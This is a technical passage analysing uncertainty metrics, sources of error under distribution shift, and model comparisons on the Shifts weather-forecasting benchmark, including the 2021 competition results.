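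With CatBoost, total variance is better for finding errors, but disagreement is much better for recognising shifted rows. Similarly, in the precipitation task, the model's confidence in its chosen class is best for finding errors (F1-AUC 58.22%, ROC-AUC 66.20%), and the best measure of disagreement is best for recognising shifted rows (F1-AUC 56.93%, ROC-AUC 83.68%). Malinin and colleagues conclude that the choice of measure depends on the task. Total variance would be used to decide which forecasts to pass to an expert, and disagreement to decide where the training data need extending.

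The conclusion is weaker for the neural networks. Their measures of disagreement recognise shifted rows only two to four points better than total variance does, and EPKL finds errors nearly as well. (For precipitation, the table for the neural networks gives confidence a ROC-AUC of 30.68% where the entropy of the same probabilities gets 70.37%. The sign of the confidence is presumably reversed, since 100 − 30.68 is 69.32.)

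The conclusion also depends on using F1-AUC. In Lakara and colleagues' figures, EPKL has a better R-AUC than total variance on the development rows, 1.227 against 1.271. Total variance may be better at distinguishing half-degree errors from two-degree errors, and EPKL at identifying very large errors.

Malinin and colleagues say that they rank the ensemble's predictions by total variance, but their published R-AUC for the development rows, 1.227, matches the value Lakara and colleagues report for EPKL, not the one they report for total variance. The F1-AUC in the same row does match total variance. The 1.335 on the evaluation rows may therefore also be an EPKL score, in which case the score for total variance would be slightly worse than the one in the yardstick table.

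Recognising shifted rows perfectly would not be enough to find the errors. A measure that separated all shifted evaluation rows from all matched ones, but ranked rows at random within each group, would have an R-AUC of 1.58, calculated here from the ensemble's RMSE of 1.52 °C on matched rows and 2.37 °C on shifted rows. That is better than the random score of 2.00 but worse than the ensemble's actual 1.335. The ensemble must therefore rank errors better than chance within the matched rows, the shifted rows, or both. The pooled score cannot show which, and Malinin and colleagues do not give an R-AUC for the shifted rows alone, the number a user in a new climate would most want.

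### Accuracy and ranking in one number

R-AUC falls both when errors shrink and when the ranking improves, so two very different models can have the same score. A model with an RMSE of 1.63 °C and completely uninformative uncertainty would get about 1.33, the same as the CatBoost ensemble, whose RMSE is 2.00 °C. Comparing R-AUC with its value under random ranking helps to separate the two effects. Going from one CatBoost model to ten lowers R-AUC by 0.985 and the random-ranking value by 0.33, so greater accuracy explains about a third of the gain and better ranking the rest.

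A more thorough correction measures how far a ranking is from the perfect one. *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression* (2024) describes the usual version, the area under the sparsification error curve (AUSE). To compute it, one drops the most uncertain rows step by step, averages the error over the remaining rows, and subtracts the result for a ranking by actual error. AUSE still grows with the overall size of the errors, so *Image Fidelity is Not Field Fidelity* (2026), a study of reconstructing temperature and density fields from images, divides it by the value for a random ranking. A score of 0 then means a perfect ranking, 1 means no better than random, and above 1 means worse than random. With the same correction applied to the R-AUC values of the four-row example, the ranking with one confident error scores (2.23 − 0.87)/(1.78 − 0.87), or about 1.5.

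### Whether the variance has the right size

None of these areas depends on the size of the stated variance. Multiplying every variance by 100 makes a model's prediction intervals ten times as wide but leaves the ranking, and therefore R-AUC, F1-AUC and AUSE, unchanged. The title of *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong* (2026), a study of ensemble forecasts of river flow, describes this failure.

Lakara and colleagues propose several additional scores to deal with this, and test them on the CatBoost models and the development rows. The simplest is RMSE/RMV, where RMV (root mean variance) is the square root of the average stated variance. The ratio should be close to 1, and a value above 1 means the stated variances are too small on average. Like average coverage, the overall ratio can be close to 1 when opposite faults on matched and shifted rows cancel out, so Lakara and colleagues plot it at every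 retention level. The ensemble's ratio stays much closer to 1 than the single model's.

The expected normalised calibration error, ENCE, which they take from earlier work by Levi and colleagues, deals with the cancellation directly. One sorts the rows by stated variance, cuts them into N bins, and averages the relative gap between stated and actual error:

$$\text{ENCE}=\frac1N\sum_{b=1}^{N}\frac{|\mathrm{RMV}(b)-\mathrm{RMSE}(b)|}{\mathrm{RMV}(b)} .$$

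The ensemble's ENCE is 1.084 and the single model's is 3.551. A bin in which the stated error is too large can contribute at most 1, so an average above 1 means that the stated error is too small in at least one bin. If this is true of every bin, the ensemble's errors are on average about twice as large as stated, and the single model's about four and a half times as large. If the errors are also normally distributed, an interval meant to contain 95% of the true temperatures would contain roughly 65% for the ensemble and 33% for the single model. Half of the development rows are shifted, but Lakara and colleagues don't report ENCE separately for them, so it is unclear how much of the overconfidence comes from the shift.

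A model can get a perfect ENCE of zero by predicting the same variance for every row, as long as that variance is right on average. Levi and colleagues had suggested also reporting the coefficient of variation C_v, which is the standard deviation of the predicted uncertainties divided by their mean. Lakara and colleagues combine the two into one score, LENCE, which is the logarithm of ENCE + 1/C_v. LENCE is 1.297 for the ensemble and 1.680 for the single model.

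ENCE and C_v are more useful reported separately than combined into LENCE. For the ensemble, 1/C_v supplies 2.58 of the 3.67 inside the logarithm, so the score depends more on how varied the uncertainties are than on how well calibrated they are. A model with an ENCE of 1.5 and a C_v of 0.8 would get a LENCE of 1.01, better than the 1.23 of a far better calibrated model with an ENCE of 0.1 and a C_v of 0.3. Adding random noise to the variances is also an easy way to raise C_v without making the uncertainties more informative.

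### A measure that needs the answer

Their most striking result is for a new uncertainty measure, the LL-Fisher uncertainty:

$$\text{LL-FU}=\max\!\left(0,\tfrac12\ln 2\pi\sigma^2\right)+\frac{(x-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

With LL-FU, the ensemble's R-AUC on the development rows drops from 1.271 to 0.584, and its F1-AUC rises from 52.2% to 70.1%. Lakara and colleagues regard this as evidence that LL-FU is a better measure.

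The meaning of LL-FU depends on x, which the paper describes as a prediction with mean μ and variance σ². If x were the model's own predicted mean, the squared term would vanish and LL-FU would depend only on the variance. For a single model, LL-FU and the variance would then give very nearly the same ranking, and so nearly the same R-AUC. But the reported values are 0.774 for LL-FU and 1.887 for the variance. A single model supplies no other number that could be x, so x is almost certainly the true temperature.

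LL-FU contains the squared error that R-AUC then uses to judge it, so comparing it with total variance is circular. The scores support this reading because no ranking can reach an F1-AUC above about 71.5%. A value of 70.1% is therefore close to perfect, and a ranking that good requires knowing the errors. A weather service could not compute LL-FU for tomorrow's forecast because the error would not yet be known.

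LL-FU makes some sense as a score calculated after the temperature is known. Apart from a constant and the floor at zero, it is the loss used to train a model to output a mean and a variance, and its average over a test set is close to the usual log-likelihood score. The floor makes it slightly worse for this purpose, because reducing the predicted variance below about 0.16 doesn't lower the first term any further, even when such a small variance is justified.

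Lakara and colleagues offer the mean weighted squared error (MWSE) only as a secondary aid. It averages the product of each squared error and its stated uncertainty. For the four squared errors used earlier, stated uncertainties of 0.25, 1, 4 and 9 give 24.5 when they are in the same order as the errors and 3.1 when reversed, so a better ranking raises the MWSE. But larger errors raise it too, as does inflating every variance. The ensemble's MWSE grows faster with retention than the single model's, and Lakara and colleagues infer that the ensemble responds more to shift, but the curve alone can't support that inference.

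### Scoring the whole predicted distribution

Weather forecasters have a standard score that covers accuracy and the size of the uncertainty together, the continuous ranked probability score or CRPS. It compares the full predicted distribution with the one temperature that occurred. If F(z) is the predicted probability that the temperature will be at most z, and y is the temperature measured,

$$\text{CRPS}=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\bigl(F(z)-\mathbf 1[z\ge y]\bigr)^2\,dz .$$

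The score is in degrees, and lower is better. For a forecast that states no uncertainty at all it equals the absolute error. For a normal prediction there is a closed form. With z = (y − μ)/σ, and Φ and φ the standard normal distribution and density,

$$\text{CRPS}=\sigma\left[z\,(2\Phi(z)-1)+2\varphi(z)-\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}\right].$$

| CRPS (°C) | Stated σ = 1 °C | Stated σ = 3 °C | Stated σ = 10 °C |
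|---|---|---|---|
| Actual error 0.5 °C | 0.33 | 0.73 | 2.35 |
| Actual error 3 °C | 2.44 | 1.81 | 2.69 |

A model that always predicts a σ of 10 °C scores badly in both rows of the table, and one that always predicts 1 °C scores badly when the error is large. A forecaster gets the lowest expected CRPS by reporting the distribution they believe. Large confident errors also dominate CRPS less than they dominate the log-likelihood. When σ is 1 °C and the error grows from 3 to 10 °C, CRPS rises about fourfold, from 2.4 to 9.4, while the squared term in the log-likelihood rises elevenfold, from 4.5 to 50.

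CRPS would have exposed the multiplied variances that R-AUC misses, and it needs neither bins nor a threshold for what is acceptable. Like R-AUC, though, it combines accuracy and the quality of the uncertainty estimates in a single number. It also doesn't show what a user would gain by passing the most uncertain predictions to someone else. Neither Malinin and colleagues nor Lakara and colleagues report it for the weather data. Reporting R-AUC with its random value, ENCE and CRPS separately for matched and shifted rows would take little work and fill most of these gaps.

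### The dispute over risk-coverage areas

Researchers who work on classifiers have been arguing about the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is closely related to R-AUC. A risk-coverage curve divides the errors among the kept predictions by the number kept, while the Shifts curve divides them by the total number of rows.

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) criticises AURC for giving far too much weight to confident failures. AURC divides the number of failures among the kept predictions by the number kept, so one failure counts heavily when the forecaster has kept only a few. The paper proposes dividing by the total number of predictions instead and calls the resulting area AUGRC. Malinin and colleagues already divide by the total, so R-AUC has the same form as AUGRC, with squared errors in place of misclassifications, and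 largely escapes this criticism.

The size of the difference follows from a formula in *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025). If a prediction is more confident than a share G of the others, AURC gives its error the weight −ln(1 − G), and R-AUC gives it the weight G. A prediction in the top 1% by confidence therefore gets at least 4.6 times the average weight in AURC, with no upper limit, but never more than twice the average in R-AUC. On the four-row example with one confident error, averaging the error among the kept rows over the four retention levels gives 5.15, which is 45% worse than random, while R-AUC is 25% worse.

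Later papers still use AURC. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* treats it as a sensible summary over all possible thresholds and uses its weighting to study training losses. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) shows how to estimate it from limited data. Neither paper directly answers the objection, but AURC can be defended depending on what happens to the rejected predictions. If an expert handles them, the service's total error matters, so dividing by all rows is right. If the service withholds them, its users see only the remaining forecasts and care about the error among those, which is the case for AURC.

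Both kinds of area also ignore the consequences of errors. *UtilityBench* (2026), a benchmark for language models, proves that a score which depends only on the order of right and wrong answers can't distinguish two systems whose mistakes have different consequences. Such a score can even rank the more harmful system higher. F1-AUC has this property, since it counts errors of 1.1 °C and 11 °C alike. R-AUC takes the size of the error into account but not its consequences. It counts a forecast of 2 °C for a night that turns out to be −1 °C, which may leave roads without salt, the same as a forecast of 22 °C for an afternoon that reaches 19 °C.

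## How much of the error comes from season, climate or harder weather

The CatBoost ensemble's error is 0.85 °C higher on shifted rows, but the canonical split can't show how much of that increase comes from climate and how much from time of year. Early summer in a cold climate may also be harder to forecast than autumn and winter in a warm one, even for a model trained on plenty of data from both. Malinin and colleagues partly separated these causes in a further experiment. They kept the test rows the same and added training rows that the canonical split leaves out.

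### Adding the missing climates and the missing months

CatBoost models were trained on the original data and on three enlarged versions of it. The table gives their scores on the shifted evaluation rows.

| Training data | What is still new in the test rows | RMSE, ensemble (°C) | RMSE, single model (°C) | Precipitation accuracy, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: original | climates and months | 2.37 | 2.60 | 46.7% |
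| B: missing climates added | months | 2.26 | 2.62 | 50.4% |
| C: missing months added | climates | 2.16 | 2.28 | 50.2% |
| D: both added | neither, according to Malinin and colleagues | 2.04 | 2.15 | 53.0% |

Adding the missing months lowers the ensemble's temperature RMSE by 0.21 °C, about twice the 0.11 °C reduction from adding the missing climates. Adding both lowers it by 0.33 °C, close to the 0.32 °C sum of the separate reductions, so the two effects are nearly independent. The shifted development rows show a similar pattern: the mean absolute error falls from 1.61 °C to 1.55 °C with the missing climates, 1.45 °C with the missing months and 1.40 °C with both. Those rows all come from snow climates, so the polar stations in the evaluation set can't be the reason for the pattern.

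For precipitation, the two additions help about equally, by 3.7 and 3.5 percentage points. Together they add 6.3 points, a little less than the sum of their separate gains.

Adding both recovers 0.33 °C of the 0.85 °C gap to matched data, or 39%, and leaves 0.52 °C. The recovered share varies with the error measure: it is 34% for mean absolute error (0.22 of 0.64 °C) and 44% for mean squared error. For precipitation, the added data recover 29% of the 21.5-point fall in accuracy. The ensemble's lead over always guessing the most common class shrinks by 13.6 points, and the added data recover 46% of that.

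### Why the single models behave differently

For single models, the effect of adding the missing climates depends on whether the missing months have already been added. Adding the climates alone raises RMSE by 0.02 °C, which is within the spread between random seeds. Adding them after the months lowers it by 0.13 °C.

*Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues, 2025) handles this problem with Shapley values, which average each cause's contribution over every order in which the causes can be added. The paper uses them to divide a brain-lesion outlining model's loss of accuracy between differences in scanning and differences in how experts had drawn the lesions. For the single weather models, the same averaging attributes 0.055 °C of the 0.45 °C improvement to the missing climates and 0.395 °C to the missing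 months. For the ensemble, the figures are 0.115 and 0.215 °C. Averaging gives one number per cause but hides that the climate data helped a single model only in combination with the other months.

The published scores contain enough information to explain the difference. For any row with true temperature y, the average squared error of M models equals the squared error of their combined prediction plus the variance of their means:

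$$\frac1M\sum_m(\mu_m-y)^2=(\mu_*-y)^2+\frac1M\sum_m(\mu_m-\mu_*)^2 .$$

If the single-model scores are averages over the ensemble's members, subtracting the ensemble's mean squared error from the single-model mean squared error gives the average disagreement among the members. The next table shows this difference, calculated from the rounded RMSE values.

| Test rows and training data | Mean squared error, single model | Mean squared error, ensemble | Average variance of means |
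|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted, original data | 6.76 | 5.62 | 1.14 |
| Shifted, missing climates added | 6.86 | 5.11 | 1.75 |
| Shifted, missing months added | 5.20 | 4.67 | 0.53 |
| Shifted, both added | 4.62 | 4.16 | 0.46 |
| Matched, original data | 2.56 | 2.31 | 0.25 |

Adding the missing climates improves the ensemble's prediction but makes the individual models disagree more about the summer rows. Averaging removes most of that disagreement, but a single model's error includes all of it. Adding the missing months cuts the disagreement by more than half.

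Malinin and colleagues used the experiment to study only accuracy, so this is also its only evidence about uncertainty. On average, the ensemble's knowledge uncertainty evidently responds more to missing months than to missing climates.

### What makes up the remaining half degree

If the last training set left no shift, the remaining 0.52 °C would not be due to shift, and comparing matched with shifted scores would exaggerate the harm from shift by a factor of about two and a half.

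But "no shift" is an overstatement, because the last training set has no rows from snow or polar climates in the months of the shifted test. According to Malinin and colleagues' descriptions, a model given the missing climates still faces new months, so the added climate rows can't come from those months. A model given the missing months still faces new climates, so the added month rows can't come from those climates. The last training set only joins these two additions. It includes winter in places like Moscow and June in warmer places, but not June in a place like Moscow. If snow that melts late in May makes the physical forecasts too warm, for example, neither addition would teach the model to correct for it.

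The harm from shift is therefore probably at least 0.33 °C and could be anything up to the full 0.85 °C. How much of the difference is due to harder weather depends on the quality of the three physical forecasts, whose error before correction Malinin and colleagues do not report. Anyone with the data could calculate it by subtracting the measured temperature from each physical model's interpolated forecast. (The interpolated CMC and WRF temperatures are in kelvin and need converting first.)

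With both additions, the ensemble's RMSE is 2.04 °C on the shifted evaluation rows and 1.54 °C on the matched development rows, a ratio of about 1.3. If the RMSE of the uncorrected forecasts were also about 1.3 times as high on the shifted rows, harder weather could explain the whole remaining gap. If the uncorrected forecasts were equally accurate on both sets, the missing combination of climate and month would be a more likely cause. This comparison would be rough because a station in a deep valley, for example, has a large uncorrected error that a model can easily learn to remove.

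The disagreement among the models gives some support to harder weather as an explanation. On shifted rows, the variance of the means is 20% of the ensemble's squared error with the original training data and about 11% with both additions. The lower figure is the same as on matched rows with the original training data. If the snow-climate summer were still very unfamiliar, the models would probably disagree more. This evidence is weak because the models may share an error.

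Training size is another possible confounder, since each addition also makes the training set larger. If size alone explained the gains, the error on matched evaluation rows should have fallen too. Instead, the ensemble's mean absolute error on those rows rose slightly, from 1.11 °C with the original data to 1.14 °C with both additions, and its precipitation accuracy fell from 68.2% to 66.7%. The gains on shifted rows must therefore come mainly from which rows were added.

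The small loss on matched rows may mean the models were too small for the more varied data, in which case larger ones would recover more of the gap. Neural networks might also divide the error differently, but Malinin and colleagues used only CatBoost here. *TRACE* (2026) proposes a bound on this kind of side effect, the change in error on the original data when a model trained on shifted data replaces the old one. The bound assumes only the inputs have shifted, which is doubtful for weather.

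A cleaner experiment would train another model on snow-climate rows from the test months, taken from stations outside the test set. Its error on the test set would show how hard those rows are for a model trained on both the season and the climate. Some other benchmarks include an unshifted reference model of this kind.

### Dividing a drop between changed inputs and a changed relation

Retraining shows how much particular extra data would help, but not whether the original model failed because the inputs were unfamiliar or because the relation between inputs and temperature had changed. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) presents a method, DISDE, that divides an increase in error between these two causes without retraining the model. DISDE needs rows with known outcomes from both the training source and the new setting (the target).

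The relation can only be compared for inputs that occur in both places. Suppose a temperature model has these average squared errors:

| Weather | Share of source rows | Share of target rows | Error in source | Error in target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cool | 60% | 0% | 1 | – |
| Mild | 40% | 50% | 2 | 3 |
| Hot | 0% | 50% | – | 5 |

The overall error rises by 2.6, from 1.4 in the source to 4.0 in the target. Only mild weather occurs in both, and there the error rises from 2.0 to 3.0 although the inputs are the same, so 1.0 of the increase comes from a changed relation between inputs and output. The other 1.6 comes from changed inputs. The target lacks the source's easy cool rows, which adds 0.6 (from 1.4 to 2.0), and has difficult hot rows, which add 1.0 (from 3.0 to 4.0).

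In general, let P be the source, Q the target, and R_P(x) and R_Q(x) the model's average error in each for rows with input x. With a shared distribution S over inputs that are common in both, the increase in error is

$$\underbrace{\mathbb E_S[R_P]-\mathbb E_P[R_P]}_{\text{inputs, source to shared}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E_S[R_Q-R_P]}_{\text{changed relation}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb E_S[R_Q]}_{\text{inputs, shared to target}} .$$

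Real inputs don't fall into three neat groups, so Cai and colleagues make S proportional to pq/(p + q), where p and q are the densities of the inputs in source and target. S is large only where both densities are large. To estimate it, they train a classifier to predict from the inputs whether a row comes from the source or the target. With equal numbers of rows from each, a source row's weight is its predicted probability of coming from the target, and a target row's weight is its predicted probability of coming from the source. Rows that the classifier identifies with certainty get a weight of zero. Cai and colleagues report that their conclusions were not very sensitive to how S was defined.

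One test of DISDE used shifts with known causes, constructed from US census data. A model trained to predict employment in West Virginia without education data was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland, where people tend to be better educated. DISDE attributed a substantial part of the drop to a change in the relation between the inputs and employment. Adding education to the inputs raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%.

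In a second test, they trained a model only on people aged 25 or under and applied it to the general population. DISDE attributed most of the drop in accuracy to inputs that were rare or absent in training, and collecting new training data from all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When young people were only overrepresented in the training data, more of the drop fell under the first term of the formula, which suggests that the training data already contained the relevant people but too few of them. Giving those people more weight in training raised accuracy from 69% to 80% without new data.

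Cai and colleagues also examined satellite images, with training images from before 2013 and target images from 2016 onwards. DANN, a method that learns features that look alike in the training and target images, reduced the loss due to changed inputs. But the loss due to a changed relation between inputs and labels grew, and DANN was no more accurate on the target images than ordinary training.

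DISDE does not isolate the error from harder weather either. If the physical forecasts scatter more widely around the true temperature in snow climates, the model's error will be larger there for the same inputs, and DISDE will count this as a change in the relation between inputs and temperature. That is correct by its definition, but more training data would not reduce the scatter. The last term of the formula is similarly ambiguous. Errors on new inputs may be large because the model hasn't learned those inputs or because nobody could predict the temperature well from them.

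### Which kind of change dominates in tables

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied DISDE to natural shifts in their benchmark, WhyShift, which uses five datasets of US census records and traffic data. For each of 169 pairs of source and target, they decomposed the drop in accuracy of the best model built with XGBoost, a gradient-boosting program similar to CatBoost. The table shows six natural shifts and one simulated one.

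| Task and change | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share due to changed relation | R² between source and target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Road accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
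| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, mostly young to mostly older people (simulated) | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

In all five changes of place, most of the drop comes from a changed relation. Liu and colleagues chose these examples to cover a range, but the wider set gives a similar result. Among pairs where accuracy fell by more than 8 points, a changed relation accounted for over half of the fall in 87.2% of cases (80% in their introduction). They suggest that the cause is missing inputs, such as the state of the local economy, which a census record does not include. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, an August 2025 revision of the paper, covers eight datasets and 172 pairs and again finds that changed relations are the most common kind of shift.

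The last column of the table shows how well a model's accuracy in the source predicts its accuracy in the target, across many versions of 22 algorithms. Source accuracy is a fairly good predictor when the inputs change, but a poor one when the relation between inputs and outputs changes. Choosing a model for a new place because it has the best score on matched data is therefore riskier than the average drop in accuracy suggests.

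Liu and colleagues also use relative regret, which accounts for harder test rows. It is a model's error on the target divided by the lowest error that any model of the same type could achieve there, minus 1. In the weather experiment, the ensemble trained with both additions can stand in for that best model. The precipitation error on shifted rows is 53.3% with the original data and 47.0% with both additions, which gives a relative regret of 13%. A model trained on the test climates in the test months could probably do better, so the true regret is likely to be higher. Comparing matched with shifted rows makes the damage look much greater, because the error with the original data rises by 68%, from 31.8% to 53.3%.

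The WhyShift results would suggest that missing climates mainly change the relation between inputs and outcome, while missing months mainly bring unfamiliar inputs. The evidence for months is thin because it comes from a single health insurance dataset, and seven years of social change are not much like a change of season. The weather experiment can't distinguish between these two sources of error, since rows from the missing climates or months could help with either one.

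DISDE could be applied to the weather data itself, but the comparison would probably rest on a shared distribution containing only the few kinds of row that occur in both sets. The inputs reveal so much about season and climate that a classifier could probably recognise most shifted rows with near certainty. Cai and colleagues allow the decomposition to use fewer columns, such as the forecast temperature alone, which would give much more overlap. But everything else that affects the measured temperature, including terrain and snow cover, would then count as part of the relation.

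## Which models held up on the shifted weather data

The CatBoost models and FT-Transformer networks of Malinin and colleagues are almost equally accurate on matched data, but the networks are clearly better on shifted data. The table gives their scores on the evaluation rows, and its last row shows the two ensembles combined.

| Model | Temperature RMSE, matched (°C) | Temperature RMSE, shifted (°C) | Precipitation accuracy, matched | Precipitation accuracy, shifted |
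|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost, single | 1.60 | 2.60 | 66.7% | 44.5% |
| FT-Transformer, single | 1.62 | 2.40 | 67.0% | 45.9% |
| CatBoost, ensemble | 1.52 | 2.37 | 68.2% | 46.7% |
| FT-Transformer, ensemble | 1.51 | 2.24 | 68.6% | 48.0% |
| Both ensembles combined | 1.48 | 2.25 | 69.0% | 48.0% |

CatBoost has the best matched RMSE of the single temperature models, by 0.02 °C, but choosing it on that basis gives an RMSE 0.20 °C higher on shifted rows. The spread between CatBoost models trained with different seeds is only 0.03 °C on those rows, so an unlucky seed doesn't explain the difference.

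The precipitation results show a similar reversal in macro F1, which gives rare classes the same weight as common ones. The CatBoost ensemble leads the FT-Transformer ensemble on matched rows, 44.1% to 38.2%, but trails it on shifted rows, 22.2% to 23.8%. Adding CatBoost to the neural ensemble lowers the temperature RMSE from 1.51 to 1.48 °C on matched rows but makes no real difference on shifted rows.

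### Whether trees fail because they cannot extrapolate

A decision tree, which groups rows by thresholds and predicts an average for each group, can go badly wrong beyond its training range. Suppose the measured temperature is always one degree below the forecast, and the training forecasts stop at 30 °C. If a tree's highest threshold is 28 °C and the training forecasts above it average 29 °C, the tree predicts 28 °C for every forecast above that threshold. When the forecast is 38 °C, the measured temperature is 37 °C, so the tree's prediction is nine degrees too low. Gradient boosting adds up many trees, but each tree's prediction is constant beyond its last threshold, so their sum is eventually constant too. A neural network often continues in a nearly straight line, which would be about right in this example.

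Bondarenko and Kolesnikov both offer this as a reason why networks do better on the weather data. Bondarenko illustrates it with synthetic data, on which a tree beats a straight line within the training range but fails badly outside it, while a three-layer network does well in both. He adds that trees are built greedily, one split at a time, and so may miss better combinations of splits, but that should also hurt them on matched rows, where CatBoost does as well as the FT-Transformer. Kolesnikov calls the explanation plausible but doesn't test it.

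The weather scores don't prove that temperatures outside the training range explain CatBoost's larger errors on shifted data. Tropical and dry climates supply 35% of the training rows, and the training months include the southern summer, so the training data contain plenty of hot days. Summer afternoons in snow climates will seldom be hotter than all of them. Very cold rows are more likely to be a problem, since the shifted evaluation set includes polar climates and June is midwinter in Antarctica. But the shifted development rows all come from snow climates in July and August, and the single CatBoost model is still 0.17 °C worse on them than the single FT-Transformer (2.30 against 2.13 °C).

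CatBoost's higher error also seems to come partly from its predictions varying more between seeds than FT-Transformer's. On shifted evaluation rows, a single CatBoost model has a mean squared error 1.00 higher than a single FT-Transformer (6.76 against 5.76), but the difference between the two ensembles is only 0.60 (5.62 against 5.02). So variation between seeds, which averaging largely removes, accounts for about 40% of the gap. If the cause were that all the models' predictions stayed flat beyond the same training range, their errors would be much the same and averaging would remove little.

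This instability is useful for detecting shifted rows. For CatBoost, the average variance of the means grows from about 0.25 on matched rows to 1.14 on shifted rows, but for the FT-Transformer it grows only from 0.34 to 0.74. That fits the earlier finding that CatBoost's disagreement is a much better signal of shifted rows, even though its predictions for them are worse.

Unfamiliar combinations of ordinary values may matter more than extreme values. In the training data, a midday sun 50 degrees above the horizon seldom occurs with a cold winter climate. When this combination appears in June, a decision tree bases its prediction on whichever training rows fell on the same side of its thresholds, and those rows may come from quite different weather. A different random seed changes the thresholds, and so changes the prediction. Neural network predictions are also guesses here, but they tend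 to change more gradually between familiar cases.

Training CatBoost to predict a correction to one of the physical forecasts, instead of the temperature itself, would help separate these explanations. The correction is the measured temperature minus the forecast, and adding it back to the forecast would let CatBoost's predictions go beyond the training range. If CatBoost still did worse than the networks on shifted rows, a limit on the predicted temperature couldn't be the main reason.

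### The 2021 competition

The Shifts competition at NeurIPS 2021, a machine-learning conference, ranked 73 submitted methods on the weather data by R-AUC, the area under the error-retention curve, using all evaluation rows. Bondarenko took the first three places with variants of one method, and the organisers' CatBoost ensemble came 55th. The table also shows where the organisers' other models, which were not competition entries, would have ranked.

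| Method | Place | R-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Bondarenko's full method | 1 | 1.141 |
| The same without binned inputs | 2 | 1.142 |
| CatBoost and FT-Transformer ensembles combined | – | 1.151 |
| Bondarenko's method without binned inputs, simpler side task | 3 | 1.153 |
| CabbeanWeather | 4 | 1.158 |
| KDDI Research | 5 | 1.159 |
| FT-Transformer, ensemble | – | 1.168 |
| FT-Transformer, dropout ensemble | – | 1.321 |
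| CatBoost, ensemble of ten | 55 | 1.335 |

The winning method is an ensemble of 20 deep networks. Bondarenko built it as follows.

1. He replaced missing inputs with −1 and sorted the values of each column into quantile bins, which hold roughly equal numbers of rows. The number of the bin then stood in for the original value. He rescaled the bin numbers to mean 0 and variance 1 and removed linear correlations between columns. The temperatures to be predicted were only rescaled.
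2. Each network has 18 hidden layers of 512 units. After the twelfth layer it has a side task based on coarse temperature classes. In the full method this task is contrastive, which means that the network learns to give rows of the same class similar internal values and rows of different classes dissimilar ones.
3. After the eighteenth layer, the network outputs the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution for the temperature. Its training loss is the negative log-likelihood, as for the CatBoost baseline.
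4. He trained the 20 networks on different divisions of the training data into training and validation rows, keeping the mix of temperature classes similar in each, and averaged the resulting models.

Signals tend to shrink or grow as they pass through many layers, and then the early layers learn very slowly. To prevent this, the networks are self-normalising. The input s to each unit passes through

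$$f(s)=1.0507\cdot\begin{cases} s & s>0\\ 1.6733\,(e^{s}-1) & s\le 0.\end{cases}$$

With suitably scaled random starting weights, these constants keep each layer's outputs close to mean 0 and variance 1. An automatic search had chosen 12 layers for a network with no side task. When Bondarenko added a side task, he raised the number to 18 by hand.

The three variants differ in only two ways. Binning the inputs improved R-AUC by 0.001, and the contrastive side task improved it by 0.012 over ordinary classification into temperature classes. Together these gains are about 6% of the winner's lead over the CatBoost ensemble. All three entries use many layers, a side task and an ensemble, so comparing them doesn't show what each of these contributes. The paper's title, *More layers!*, therefore claims more than the leaderboard supports. Bondarenko himself says it is too early to conclude from this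 result that deep learning is generally better for tabular data, and asks for comparisons on more datasets.

Like a tree, the binned network cannot extrapolate beyond the training range in any single column. A forecast higher than any in the training data falls into the top bin, so the network receives the same number for it as for the hottest training forecasts. The binned network still won, and the variant that received the extreme values scored no better. Either few shifted rows lie outside the range of the training columns, or extrapolating beyond that range matters little for the score.

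In *Regularizations Are All You Need*, Gilda, Bhandari and colleagues apply an ensemble of Bayesian models to the competition data and divide the training set carefully. A Bayesian model has a probability distribution over its parameters instead of one fixed value for each, so even a single model can represent some knowledge uncertainty. They report predictions that are more accurate and more robust than those of standard libraries, but call the results preliminary. The division of the training set matters because a random validation set would share the training seasons and climates. Validating on a withheld climate or month would come closer to the real task without using any shifted rows.

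Because R-AUC ignores the size of the stated variances, the leaderboard can't show whether anyone's prediction intervals had the right width.

### How much of the winning margin came from using networks

Most of the winning entry's improvement over the organisers' CatBoost ensemble appears to come from using transformers. Replacing that ensemble with an ensemble of FT-Transformers lowers R-AUC from 1.335 to 1.168, which is 86% of the way to the winning score. Combining the two ensembles lowers it to 1.151, or 95% of the way, and would have earned third place. Neither alternative uses a contrastive side task or binned inputs like Bondarenko's.

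Roughly three-fifths of the improvement in R-AUC from CatBoost to FT-Transformers comes from smaller errors. If the FT-Transformer ensemble had ranked its errors as well as the CatBoost ensemble did, relative to a random ranking, its RMSE of 1.92 °C would have given an R-AUC of about 1.23. The rest of the drop, from 1.23 to 1.168, comes from better ranking. Bondarenko's entries can't be divided this way because he reports R-AUC without RMSE.

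A dropout ensemble needs only one trained network, but it does much less well than separately trained FT-Transformers in both accuracy and ranking. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training. If it stays on during prediction, the network gives a slightly different answer each time it runs, and the spread of the answers serves as a measure of uncertainty. On the pooled evaluation rows, this method has an RMSE of 2.01 °C and an R-AUC of 1.321, against 2.00 °C and 1.335 for ten CatBoost models. Malinin and colleagues infer that its uncertainty estimates are better than CatBoost's, but the difference is small. The dropout ensemble improves on a random ranking by 35% and CatBoost by 33%. The larger margin of the separately trained FT-Transformers over CatBoost therefore comes partly from training several networks, as well as from the choice of network.

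### Training methods designed for robustness

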